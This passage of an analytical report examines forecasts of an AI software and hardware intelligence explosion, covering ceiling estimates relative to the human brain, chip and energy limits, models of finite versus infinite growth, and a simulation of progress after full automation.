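Even with enough chips, data and training time, software would eventually stop improving. A given set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, so one of them must be the best. Forethought points out that no software could make a pocket calculator as capable as a top human expert. This ceiling limits how much AI's capabilities could improve on fixed hardware.

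That argument shows that there is a ceiling, but not how high it is. To estimate the height, Forethought first compares AI training with human learning, then considers how much more efficiently a system could learn than a person does.

### How far is AI from the human brain?

Forethought assumes that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person becomes an expert with

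10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 calculations.

Forethought then supposes that a company needs 10^28 calculations to train the first AI system capable of full automation. That is about a tenth of what Epoch AI expected the largest company to manage by the end of the decade. On these figures, the AI system needs 10,000 times as much computation as a person to learn the same job.

The comparison also assumes that the trained system does as much research per calculation as a human brain. Forethought chose this assumption partly because it fits the labour multiplier of 900. A company that uses 10^28 calculations in a four-month training run has chips that do about 10^21 calculations a second, which could run a million AI researchers at 10^15 calculations a second each. If the company has 1,000 human researchers, that is 1,000 AI researchers per person. This is close to the multiplier of 900, which is equivalent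 to 30 AI systems per person, each thinking 30 times as fast.

Nobody knows exactly how much computation the brain does or how much training the first such system will need, so Forethought uses a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for the gap.

The 10^24 calculations don't include evolution, which had already produced the brain's learning algorithm. The brain is evidence that an efficient algorithm exists, and that it can be fairly short, since Forethought estimates that the human genome contains about a billion bits of information. But the brain's existence doesn't show how much research it would take to find a similar algorithm for computers.

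### How much better than the brain could AI learn?

Forethought lists seven ways in which a learning system could outperform the brain.

| Source of improvement | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from biological constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
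| Extending the differences between more and less able people | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| **All seven multiplied together** | **7,000 to 90 trillion** | **4 to 14** |

The largest factor comes from research on language models. In its 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, DeepMind found that a model uses computing power best when it learns from about 20 tokens per parameter. The brain has around 10^14 synapses, which play a similar role to parameters. If a person takes in one piece of data a second, they receive only about 10^9 pieces in 30 years, or one for every 100,000 synapses. That is two million times less than the Chinchilla ratio requires. If the same rule applied to the brain, a smaller system with more data could match it with about 30,000 times less computation. People can't learn this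 way because they would have to live for thousands of years to take in enough data. Forethought acknowledges that the best ratio of data to synapses for a brain may be completely different.

The next two factors also concern data. A human expert studies for at most eight hours a day, while an AI system can train around the clock, which gives a factor of 3. Good teaching helps people learn much faster, and AI could prepare even better training material, including examples of superhuman work.

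Biology restricts the brain in several ways. Signals move slowly between distant regions, and each synapse changes only in response to nearby activity, whereas AI training can adjust an entire network at once. But chips have constraints too, such as the time it takes to fetch data from memory. And evolution could develop the brain's hardware and algorithm together, which a company with fixed chips can't do.

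The factor for differences between people comes from a rough calculation in which doubling the computation behind a person's learning is worth about 30 IQ points, so an extra 100 points would be worth a factor of 10. Forethought argues that better algorithms are possible because evolution searches blindly and can get stuck with poor designs. For example, one nerve in the giraffe runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began. Finally, people have to coordinate through language, while copies of an AI system could share their internal states directly.

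### From 14 orders of magnitude to 10

Forethought considered 14 orders of magnitude extremely high and suspected that some of the gains overlap. Better data, for example, is partly just more relevant data. It therefore lowered the top of the range to 10. Adding the gap between AI and the brain gives

(2 to 6) + (4 to 10) = 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

The limit would then be between a million and 10 quadrillion times the level at full automation. Ordinary AI progress, at tenfold growth a year, would take 6 to 16 years to reach it. Forethought's simulation treats every value in this range as equally likely.

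No calculation supports the size of the reduction. An early version of the paper gave the upper total as 12 orders of magnitude because of an arithmetic mistake, then lowered it to 10 to allow for overlap. When a reader pointed out that the factors add up to 14, Tom Davidson, one of the paper's two authors, corrected the total but kept the 10. This raised the allowance for overlap from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000, although nobody had found more overlap.

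### How good is the evidence?

Another reader objected that the paper offers almost no evidence for these factors, and asked why fundamentally better algorithms should give a 3- to 30-fold gain rather than a 300-fold or 3-million-fold one. Known physical limits barely constrain the answer. The reader also worried that a detailed mathematical model would make people overestimate how much evidence supported its results.

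Davidson replied that he had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the size of each gain. He argued that their guesses still provide some information, because they could have found no large improvements beyond the brain. Readers can also check the reasoning behind some of the factors, such as the shortage of data. But he agreed that the uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulation. The paper now calls the distance to the ceiling "a massive remaining uncertainty" and says that some gains could exceed even its upper estimates.

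A higher limit would make little difference to a forecast of a 100-fold to 10,000-fold gain. Davidson reran the simulation with a limit 16 orders of magnitude above the brain instead of 10. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed, while the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose by roughly ten percentage points.

A much lower ceiling would matter more, but the simulation excludes any ceiling below a million-fold gain. On Forethought's central figures, a ceiling of 10,000 times would mean that no system could learn more efficiently than a person. All seven improvements would have to provide no gain, which seems unlikely because the brain's signals are so slow and a person sees so little data in a lifetime. The ceiling would also be lower if the brain does more computation than Forethought assumes. At 10^17 calculations a second, a person's learning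 would take 10^26 calculations, and AI would be only 100 times less efficient. Even then, a ceiling of 10,000 times would allow only a 100-fold improvement on the brain, far less than the lowest combined estimate in the table.

Past gains give some reason to doubt that the limit is this high. Forethought notes that the largest gain in training efficiency Epoch AI reported was about 100-fold over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. Longer records include larger gains. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold cut in training time from 2019 to 2026, and the estimated gain in language model training between 2012 and 2023 is 22,000-fold. But 22,000-fold is only 4.3 orders of magnitude, well short of Forethought's minimum of 6.

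However, these records measure how much less computation it takes to reach the same performance, while Forethought's ceiling concerns how much more capable AI could become with the same computation. The first kind of gain probably runs out sooner, because no algorithm could train a human-level system with the tiny amount of computation that GPT-4 needs to produce one token. To measure the second kind, researchers could train the best possible modern model with the amount of computation used to train GPT-2. Davidson didn't know of any data from such a test and accepted that this weakens the historical argument for a low ceiling.

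The same distinction raises a problem for the largest factor in Forethought's table, the 30,000-fold gain from more data, which is a saving in computing at fixed performance. If that gain were real, a system could learn as much as a human adult with about 3 × 10^19 calculations, roughly a ten-thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. That is hard to believe, and the value of extra data for a system with a fixed computing budget could be quite different. Still, removing this factor would lower the bottom of Forethought's range only from 6 orders of magnitude to 5, or 100,000-fold.

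Computer hardware shows that a technology can improve more than 10,000-fold. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that modern processors do about a quadrillion times as many calculations per unit of energy as ENIAC, an electronic computer from 1946. But that improvement took almost eight decades. Early computers were also far less efficient than the brain, so they had more room to improve than AI software would have if it started only 10,000-fold behind the brain.

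### How much could better chips add?

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops besides software. AI could design better chips, and AI-controlled robots could eventually build more of them. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates a ceiling for all three loops.

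Its figure for software is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. It uses the same method but assumes that training takes 10^29 calculations instead of 10^28, which widens AI's efficiency gap with the brain to five orders of magnitude and so leaves more room to improve. Davidson and colleagues also use 12 in their main text, though their summary gives 13.

The note measures chip technology by how many calculations a chip can do with one joule of energy. Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for chips of the current type by adding the energy transistors use to switch on and off to the energy wires use to carry signals between them. At the middle of the estimated ranges, each comes to about 5 × 10^-17 joules per low-precision calculation.

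The central estimate of the limit at 16-bit precision is 2.9 × 10^14 calculations per joule. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 1.4 × 10^12, so future chips could be around 200 times as energy-efficient, with a range from 50 to 1,000 times.

A different kind of chip could go further. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a joule is enough for at most 3 × 10^20 erasures. A calculation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one loses at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is therefore

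3 × 10^20 / 10 = 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule.

Forethought estimates that today's chips are at about 10^13, which leaves room for a 3 million-fold improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might exceed this limit.

### How much could more chips add?

The limit on chip production depends on how much energy is available to run the chips. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Raising that share 100-fold would bring it to 10–30%. Solar power on Earth could also increase humanity's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would allow 300,000 times as much computing, which Forethought counts as 5 orders of magnitude. Collecting all the energy the sun emits would add 9 more.

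These are limits of physics, and people might stop long before reaching them. Increasing the energy supply 3,000-fold would mean capturing more than half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. But a 10,000-fold gain doesn't require that. If chips of the current type became 200 times as efficient and AI's share of electricity rose 100-fold, computing power would grow 20,000-fold without any increase in the electricity supply.

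The main obstacle for hardware is time. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories would need about a year to produce as many chips as already exist. Building new factories takes years.

| Feedback loop | Room to improve (orders of magnitude) | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | Months to train a new model | 50% |
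| Chip technology | About 2 with current types of chip, 6 in total | Many months to produce new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | About 5 on Earth, 14 with all the sun's energy | Years to build factories | 80% |

The last column gives Davidson and colleagues' rough estimates for what happens after AI has automated all the work in a loop, if regulation and other human constraints don't interfere. They consider chip production, the slowest loop, the most likely to keep speeding up because twice as many robots could build twice as many new robots. If the robots also improved their own design, output would more than double. With all three loops, effective compute could rise by about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, or 32 with all the sun's energy.

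A shortage of skilled workers could delay chip production further. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that manufacturing is unlikely to provide more than 10^36 calculations in total by 2034. That is 100 million times the 10^28 calculations in Forethought's training run, so it would hardly constrain a gain of 100 to 10,000 times.

AI might also shorten the delays. Davidson and colleagues think it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. Their evidence for hardware is that a fruit fly population, and with it the number of fly brains, can double in about a day. That doesn't show that factories could double the number of computer chips as quickly. If they could, and software kept up, a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute would take about ten days.

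### What could stop AI far below the ceiling?

A gain of 10,000 times covers only four of the 12 orders of magnitude that Forethought estimates for software. Even the lowest ceiling in its simulation is 100 times higher than that gain. The only limit in the table between 100 and 10,000 times is the one for current types of chip, and it doesn't restrict software. If AI improved by 100 to 10,000 times and then levelled off, something other than these ceilings would probably have stopped it.

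Diminishing returns could slow or stop AI's improvement before it reaches a limit. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software improves rapidly but slows after a gain of about 1,000 times. Progress picks up again only after AI has automated chip design and production, where gains start slowly. A lack of suitable data or of compute for experiments could also hold back progress, as could a decision by governments or companies to stop.

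A distant ceiling can also slow progress early, depending on how the returns to research decline. In Forethought's model, returns decline steadily. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, an *r* that starts at 1.2 falls below 1 after only about a 70-fold gain, and progress starts to slow. Forethought warns that the assumption of a steady decline could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling, or they might collapse much earlier.

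Today's methods could also reach their own limit. Ord notes that the limit on AI's abilities could be practical as well as conceptual, and such limits can be far apart. For example, current types of chip could improve about 200-fold, while Landauer's principle allows about 3 million-fold. Current methods of training language models might likewise stop improving after a 1,000-fold gain, even if an entirely different algorithm could go much further. The comparison with the brain can't rule this out, because the brain learns differently.

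## How does a bounded gain differ from an unbounded one?

A ceiling on AI's capability doesn't limit how quickly AI reaches it. Two forecasters can therefore agree about the first 1,000-fold gain, month by month, and still disagree about whether capability then levels off, keeps growing or in theory becomes infinite.

### Four kinds of growth

In exponential growth, the level of AI, *A*, rises by the same percentage every month:

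d*A*/d*t* = *kA*.

Each doubling takes the same time, and growth never stops.

Growth is faster than exponential if the percentage itself keeps rising. One equation that produces this is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* log *A*.

Here *A* squares at regular intervals, so if it starts at 2, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The growth rate rises without limit, but *A* remains finite on any date. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a "Type I" growth explosion. In their model, it happens if machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady rate.

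A "Type II" explosion reaches infinity on a particular date. The simplest equation for it is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*²,

which gives *A* = *A*₀ / (1 − *kA*₀*t*), where *A*₀ is the starting level. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and *A* becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*kA*₀). Aghion and colleagues show that this can happen if machines do all the research. In Forethought's model, any constant *r* above 1 has the same result. At the central estimate of 1.2, software would become infinite about 11 months after full automation. A 10,000-fold gain in effective compute, which takes about 32 doublings of software in Forethought's unit, would already have come after 7.4 months.

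Growth that levels off follows the logistic equation from the start of the report,

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*,

where *K* is the ceiling.

To find out whether a growth equation leads to infinity, Ord adds up the time each small improvement takes. If *A* rises at a rate *f*(*A*), a small gain d*A* takes d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the climb from *A*₀ to infinity takes

∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to infinity.

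*A* becomes infinite in a finite time if it grows at a rate of *kA*², but not if it grows at *kA* log *A*. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses a similar test to show that physical limits on energy and communication can rule out infinite growth if they slow improvement enough. But a 10,000-fold gain is only the first part of that growth, and it takes a finite time at either rate.

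The same progress can be exponential on one scale and linear on another, as with chess ratings. Growth to infinity depends less on the choice of scale, because the logarithm of *A* becomes infinite on the same date as *A*. Some measures can reach infinity harmlessly, though, such as the time between errors in a system that stops making them.

### An infinity after four years

The best-known example of infinite growth involves AI systems that design the chips they run on. Suppose each doubling of chip speed takes two years of the designers' own thinking time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. In months, the total is

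24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 48.

After *t* months, chips are 48/(48 − *t*) times as fast as at the start, and after four years they are infinitely fast.

Ord credits this example to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, but the numbers don't appear in Solomonoff's article. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers quotes them from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later marked the essay obsolete.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than one month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first five doublings take 46.5 months, as before, and make the chips 32 times as fast. A 10,000-fold gain needs another 8.3 doublings at one month each, so it arrives after 54.8 months.

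| Gain | No limit | No doubling under one month | Original pace throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 47.5 months | 48.1 months | 13 years |
| 1,000 times | 47.95 months | 51.5 months | 20 years |
| 10,000 times | 47.995 months | 54.8 months | 26.6 years |
| Infinite | 48 months | Never | Never |

The one-month minimum keeps the gain finite but delays a 10,000-fold gain by only seven months. At the original pace, the same gain would take more than 26 years.

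A ceiling at 10,000 times changes even less. If progress stops abruptly there, every entry for a finite gain stays the same. If it slows gradually, as in the logistic equation, a 100-fold gain arrives less than a day later and a 1,000-fold gain about five days later. The delay grows to a month for a 5,000-fold gain, and chips reach 99% of the ceiling more than six months late. A ceiling therefore has little effect on forecasts of gains well below it.

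### What Solomonoff calculated

The original model, from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is about how many AI researchers money can buy. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting people and AI systems together, with the human community as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.1733 × *c*.

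In the first equation, spending adds AI researchers, and adds them faster as computers get cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes computers get cheaper faster. If *c* stayed at 1, the cost of computing would halve every four years.

If the budget could buy the equivalent of the entire human community in one year at the starting price, Solomonoff calculates that *c* would become infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. A budget 100 times smaller would take less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from cheaper computing.

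Solomonoff predicted only "a growth factor of at least 100" over the 11 years, not an infinite one, and wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations have broken down. In his equations, the labour multiplier *c* passes 100 about six weeks before it becomes infinite. By then, hardware improvements have made computing about 8,700 times cheaper.

Chalmers, a philosopher, makes a similar argument in general terms. He accepts that physics limits how far speed and intelligence can grow. But he thinks human thought is probably nowhere near those limits, so both could still go far beyond the human level in a relatively short time.

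### Why infinite growth needs ever-shorter generations

All these equations assume that an improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord points out that feedback takes time, and compares AI to a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI, the length of a step is the generation time, which is how long a system needs to produce an improved successor that joins the research, and it can be months.

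These steps matter when growth is fast. Suppose each generation takes three months and raises the level of AI from *A* to *A* + *A*². Starting at 1, AI reaches 2 after three months, then 6, 42 and 1,806 by the end of the first year. After 15 months it reaches 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the level is still finite after any number of generations. If *A* instead grew continuously, at a rate of *A*² per three months, it would reach infinity at the end of the first three months, when the stepwise version has doubled.

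Ord turns this into a theorem. Let *T*ₙ be the time the *n*th generation takes and Δ*A*ₙ the improvement it brings. Then AI reaches infinity on a finite date if, and only if, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time and their improvements add up to infinity:

Σ *T*ₙ < ∞ and Σ Δ*A*ₙ = ∞.

Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so AI is still at a finite level on that date. If the improvements add up to a finite total, AI can never rise by more than that total, however many generations there are. The two conditions are also sufficient. If the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements add up to infinity, infinitely many generations finish by the date Σ *T*ₙ, and they take AI past every finite level before then.

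In the chip example, the generation times add up to 48 months and every generation doubles the speed, so both conditions hold. Any minimum generation time, even one second, makes the first condition fail.

It isn't enough for generation times to shrink towards zero, because they also have to shrink quickly. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* months, the times still add up to infinity. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 months, they add up to about 101 months. Ord combines these two cases with very different improvements:

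| | Fast improvement | Slow improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Time for generation *n* | 1/*n* months | 1/*n*^1.01 months |
| Effect of generation *n* | Multiplies *A* by 2^*A* | Adds 1/*n* to *A* |
| Ever reaches infinity? | No | Yes, after about 8.4 years |
| Passes 10,000, starting from 1 | After about 2 months | Just before 8.4 years |

The process that never reaches infinity gets to 10,000 about 50 times sooner than the process that does. The process that reaches infinity is also physically absurd, since it needs about 10^43 generations just to reach 100. Ord's theorem is therefore a strong argument against infinite growth but not against a 100-fold to 10,000-fold gain, which needs only a few large steps.

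Ord's conclusion doesn't depend on AI systems improving in distinct generations, which matters because AI companies release small updates all the time. He gets the same result from a continuous equation in which today's progress depends on the level of AI some time ago. If that delay has a minimum length, growth can be faster than exponential but can't reach infinity.

Generation time also differs from doubling time. A generation that takes two months and quadruples the level of AI has the same doubling time as one that takes one month and doubles it. If every generation takes three months but brings a larger improvement than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero without the level of AI ever becoming infinite.

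### The phases Ord expects

Ord thinks generation times will probably fall a long way and then stop falling. Some feedback loops are slow. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the tools around itself in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system. Ord expects the gains from this fast loop to run out quickly unless the underlying model changes too.

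If each generation improves AI by the same proportion, progress has four phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, each generation takes less time and progress accelerates. Once generations can't get any shorter, AI improves exponentially again, at a much faster machine pace. Finally, it nears a ceiling and levels off.

In the chip example with the one-month minimum, the accelerating phase lasts almost four years and makes chips 32 times as fast. The machine-speed phase lasts just over eight months and multiplies that speed by about 300. So most of a 10,000-fold gain can come after progress has stopped accelerating, as it does in Forethought's model when *r* is 1 and the pace never rises above the first jump.

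The result is very different if each generation brings only a small improvement. In one of Chalmers's examples, each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. Without a minimum generation time, intelligence also becomes infinite after four years. With a one-month minimum, a 10,000-fold gain in intelligence takes 97 generations, or 11.5 years. If each generation added a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion, AI would eventually improve linearly.

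Ord doubts that any of this will happen soon. He told the podcast host Wiblin in July 2026 that AI research by AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But he thinks progress could be dangerous even if it didn't keep accelerating. If AI improved 10 times as fast as it does with human researchers, companies would make a decade of progress every year.

### Can the gain be given a number?

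A ceiling on the level AI can reach limits its total gain. If AI starts at 1 and can't go above 1,000, it can improve at most 1,000-fold. A minimum generation time can limit how fast AI improves, but it doesn't cap the total gain. Either limit can exist without the other.

If only the pace of improvement is limited, the size of the gain depends on the period measured. An AI system that doubles every month improves 4,096-fold in one year and almost 17 million-fold in two, so a forecast of "1,000 times" means little without a date.

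With neither limit, even knowing the date is hardly enough to predict the size of the gain. In the original chip example, speed passes 100 times its starting level about two weeks before it becomes infinite, 1,000 times about 35 hours before and 10,000 times three and a half hours before. An error of one day in the timing could change the forecast by more than a factor of ten. Anyone who predicts a gain of 100 to 10,000 times followed by a plateau is therefore making a claim about both the speed of progress and what stops it, whether a ceiling or something else.

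### Can a rival catch up?

When two competitors grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio grows in the leader's favour. Coefficient Giving compares this to cyclists who start downhill 30 seconds apart and stay 30 seconds apart, while the distance between them grows.

Suppose a second chip designer follows the same path as the first, six months behind, with a one-month minimum and an abrupt ceiling at 10,000 times.

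| Months since the leader started | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 times |
| 36 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 times |
| 46.5 | 32 | 6.4 | 5 times |
| 54.8 | 10,000 | 156 | 64 times |
| 60.8 | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |

The leader's advantage grows during the acceleration, stays at 64 times while both double every month, and disappears six months after the leader reaches the ceiling. Without a ceiling, the leader would stay 64 times as fast as the rival. Without any limits, the leader would become infinitely fast when the rival was only 8 times as fast as at the start.

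A shorter lead matters much less. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, but the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. A company seven weeks ahead would lead by about 5% if AI doubled every two years, and by a factor of about 3 if it doubled every month.

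Rivals can also copy the leader. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers this the most convincing objection to the idea that faster-than-exponential growth would let one country leave all others behind. It tentatively concludes that the leading country in AI could do so, but only with a large and coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. A ceiling gives rivals time to catch up even if they can copy nothing. However, the leader could use a 64-fold advantage to secure more chips, or to stop its rivals, before the six months ended.

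### Would every explosion end at the same level?

Ord lists several ceilings that could stop AI's self-improvement before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself. Discussions of self-improving AI often assume that only those limits would stop it.

| Ceiling | Why progress would stop |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to learn about the world, and can't predict some chaotic systems |
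| Available resources | Even the best software and hardware would have only one star's resources for a long time |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible program |
| Training data | Some knowledge is missing from the data, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words |
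| The starting system | Weaknesses in the first self-improving AI may stall it before any of the other limits |

Two companies that reached the limits of intelligence itself would end up equal. If they ran out of data instead, the one with better data would level off higher. A company that had found a better type of algorithm could also stay ahead indefinitely, unless the other discovered or copied it. Two companies with equally efficient software would still differ if one had ten times as many chips.

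Progress might also stop because a system becomes too large or complex to improve, even though better systems are possible. The standard economic models leave this out, because their diminishing returns slow progress but never stop it. Ord's more general equation is d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*) − *g*(*A*), where *g* stands for whatever holds progress back. *g* starts near zero, and AI levels off when *g* reaches *f*.

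### Early growth rates can't settle the question

An observer who had watched the chip designers for 46.5 months and measured everything perfectly would have seen speed double five times, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. These measurements would fit speed becoming infinite six weeks later. They would fit equally well with speed doubling monthly until it reached 10,000 times its starting level, or with it stopping abruptly at 40 times.

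Ord warns that this problem is general, because whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future path. No measurement over a limited period can confirm it or rule it out without strong assumptions about the growth equation. In his example, an AI measure grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05*t²), which passes 10,000 times its starting value after about 14 months but never becomes infinite. Many economic models would nevertheless treat the first three months as the start of a climb to infinity.

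Cunningham and colleagues' test for acceleration has the same limitation, because it shows only whether the feedback loops are strong enough when they are measured.

Real measurements are also noisy. If *r* were 1.2, as Forethought estimates, the pace of software progress would be only 19% higher after five doublings of software. An observer could easily mistake that for steady exponential growth, although in the model software would reach infinity within a year.

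Ord still counts a strong feedback loop as some evidence that progress will accelerate. He also recommends watching whether the loop is getting stronger, and how quickly and how far generation times are falling. Companies could measure generation times directly, and he suggests that governments might require them to report separate figures for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

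## How large a gain do whole-process forecasts give?

A forecast of what happens after full automation has to combine the first jump, the returns to research and the ceiling, because a big jump adds little if progress soon fades, and a distant ceiling matters only if AI gets near it. Forethought combines them in a simulation that tracks software one doubling at a time on a fixed stock of chips.

### Forethought's simulation, line by line

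The simulation takes four inputs. Their values come from the surveys, research data and comparison with the brain described in earlier sections.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jump in the pace of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of overall AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour on the pace, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

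The simulation again measures software in equivalent research copies, with a recent doubling time of three months, or four doublings a year. Forethought assumes that software supplied half of all AI progress, so a year of overall progress is worth eight doublings. The median ceiling is 11 years of overall progress away, or 11 × 8 = 88 doublings.

For each doubling, the program adds the time it took to the clock. It then works out how long the next one will take:

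next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1)).

Finally, it lowers *r* by a fixed amount, chosen so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. At the medians, that amount is 1.2/88, or about 0.014.

The first doubling takes 3 months divided by 8, which is 11.4 days. The exponent is then 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05, so the second doubling takes 2^−0.05 = 0.966 times as long, or 11.0 days. By then *r* has dropped to 1.186, and the third doubling takes 10.7 days. Repeating these steps gives the whole path:

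| Gain in effective compute | Software doublings | Months since full automation | *r* | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8 | 2.7 | 1.09 | 9 days |
| 46 times | 13.3 | 4.2 | 1.02 | 9 days |
| 100 times | 16 | 5.0 | 0.98 | 9 days |
| 1,000 times | 24 | 7.3 | 0.87 | 10 days |
| 10,000 times | 32 | 10.3 | 0.76 | 14 days |
| 1 million times | 48 | 26 | 0.55 | 79 days |

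Software improves fastest during the sixteenth doubling, at almost 11 times its old pace. *r* then falls below 1 and progress gradually slows. The first year brings 35 doublings and a 27,000-fold gain in effective compute. Software returns to its old pace 29 months after full automation, when the gain has passed a million-fold.

### 10,000 times as many copies, or 10,000 times the compute?

The second row of the table shows when software has improved 10,000-fold in Forethought's unit. This improvement equals 13.3 doublings and takes 4.2 months, compared with 40 months at the old pace. Moving the ceiling anywhere within Forethought's range changes the 4.2 months by less than a week.

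But software supplied only half of recent progress, so those 40 months of software progress equal 20 months of overall progress. The same run could therefore be described as a 10,000-fold improvement or as less than two years of normal progress, made in four months. Effective compute grows only 46-fold in that time. Growing it 10,000-fold needs 32 doublings and takes six months longer.

### What happens when the inputs vary?

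Forethought ran the simulation many times with random values from the four ranges (the Monte Carlo method) and counted how often several years of overall AI progress fitted into a shorter period. The table includes two variants, one where companies have to use some of their software progress to shorten training runs and another where the speed-up builds gradually from today's AI.

| Version | 3 years of progress in 1 year | 10 years in 1 year | 3 years in 4 months | 10 years in 4 months |
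|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| Time for retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| Gradual automation | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

At tenfold growth a year, three years of progress is a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute, and ten years is 10 billion-fold. The main version therefore gives a 43% chance of gaining less than 1,000-fold in any one year, 39% of gaining between 1,000-fold and 10 billion-fold, and 18% of gaining more. In most of the runs where three years of progress happen within one year, they also happen within four months.

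In the gradual version, AI first speeds up software progress by 10%, and over five years the speed-up grows to between 2 and 32 times. Because this version starts earlier, the median *r* is 1.7 instead of 1.2, and the ceiling is 9 to 19 years away instead of 6 to 16. Forethought thinks these more favourable inputs explain why the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, so the higher figure is not evidence that gradual automation itself produces a bigger explosion.

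Forethought concludes that AI won't make 30 years of progress in one year without a radically new approach. This follows almost directly from the ceiling, since no run of the main version can contain more than 16 years of progress. The simulation does allow that pace over shorter periods. In 12% of runs, AI makes ten years of progress in four months, which is also a 30-fold pace.

The next table shows how much each input contributes to the spread. It gives the gain in effective compute in the first year when one input changes and the other three stay at their medians.

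| Input | At the low end | At the median | At the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jump | 13 times | 27,000 times | 4.6 million times |
| Returns to research, *r* | 10 times | 27,000 times | 100 billion times (the ceiling) |
| Distance to the ceiling | 2,400 times | 27,000 times | 160,000 times |
| Effect of parallel labour, *p* | 19,000 times | 27,000 times | 35,000 times |

The returns to research, *r*, matter most. Within Forethought's range for *r*, the gain after a year can be as small as ordinary progress would bring or large enough to reach the ceiling. A forecast of 100 to 10,000 times is narrow by comparison. A different choice of *p* would hardly change the first year's gain, so it matters little here that Forethought draws *p* and *r* independently, even though both depend on the same underlying exponents.

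Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advises readers to trust at most one significant figure. It considers the assumption of a fixed chip supply conservative. But the model also assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has so far, which may be too optimistic if companies have to use a lot of computing power to create data. The model leaves out the possibility that a breakthrough changes how AI works, or that current methods stop producing improvements early on, so very large and very small gains are probably more likely than it predicts. It also assumes that labour can replace experiment compute more easily than Erdil and Barnett expect. They think a software explosion would end before a tenfold gain.

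### Aschenbrenner's decade in a year

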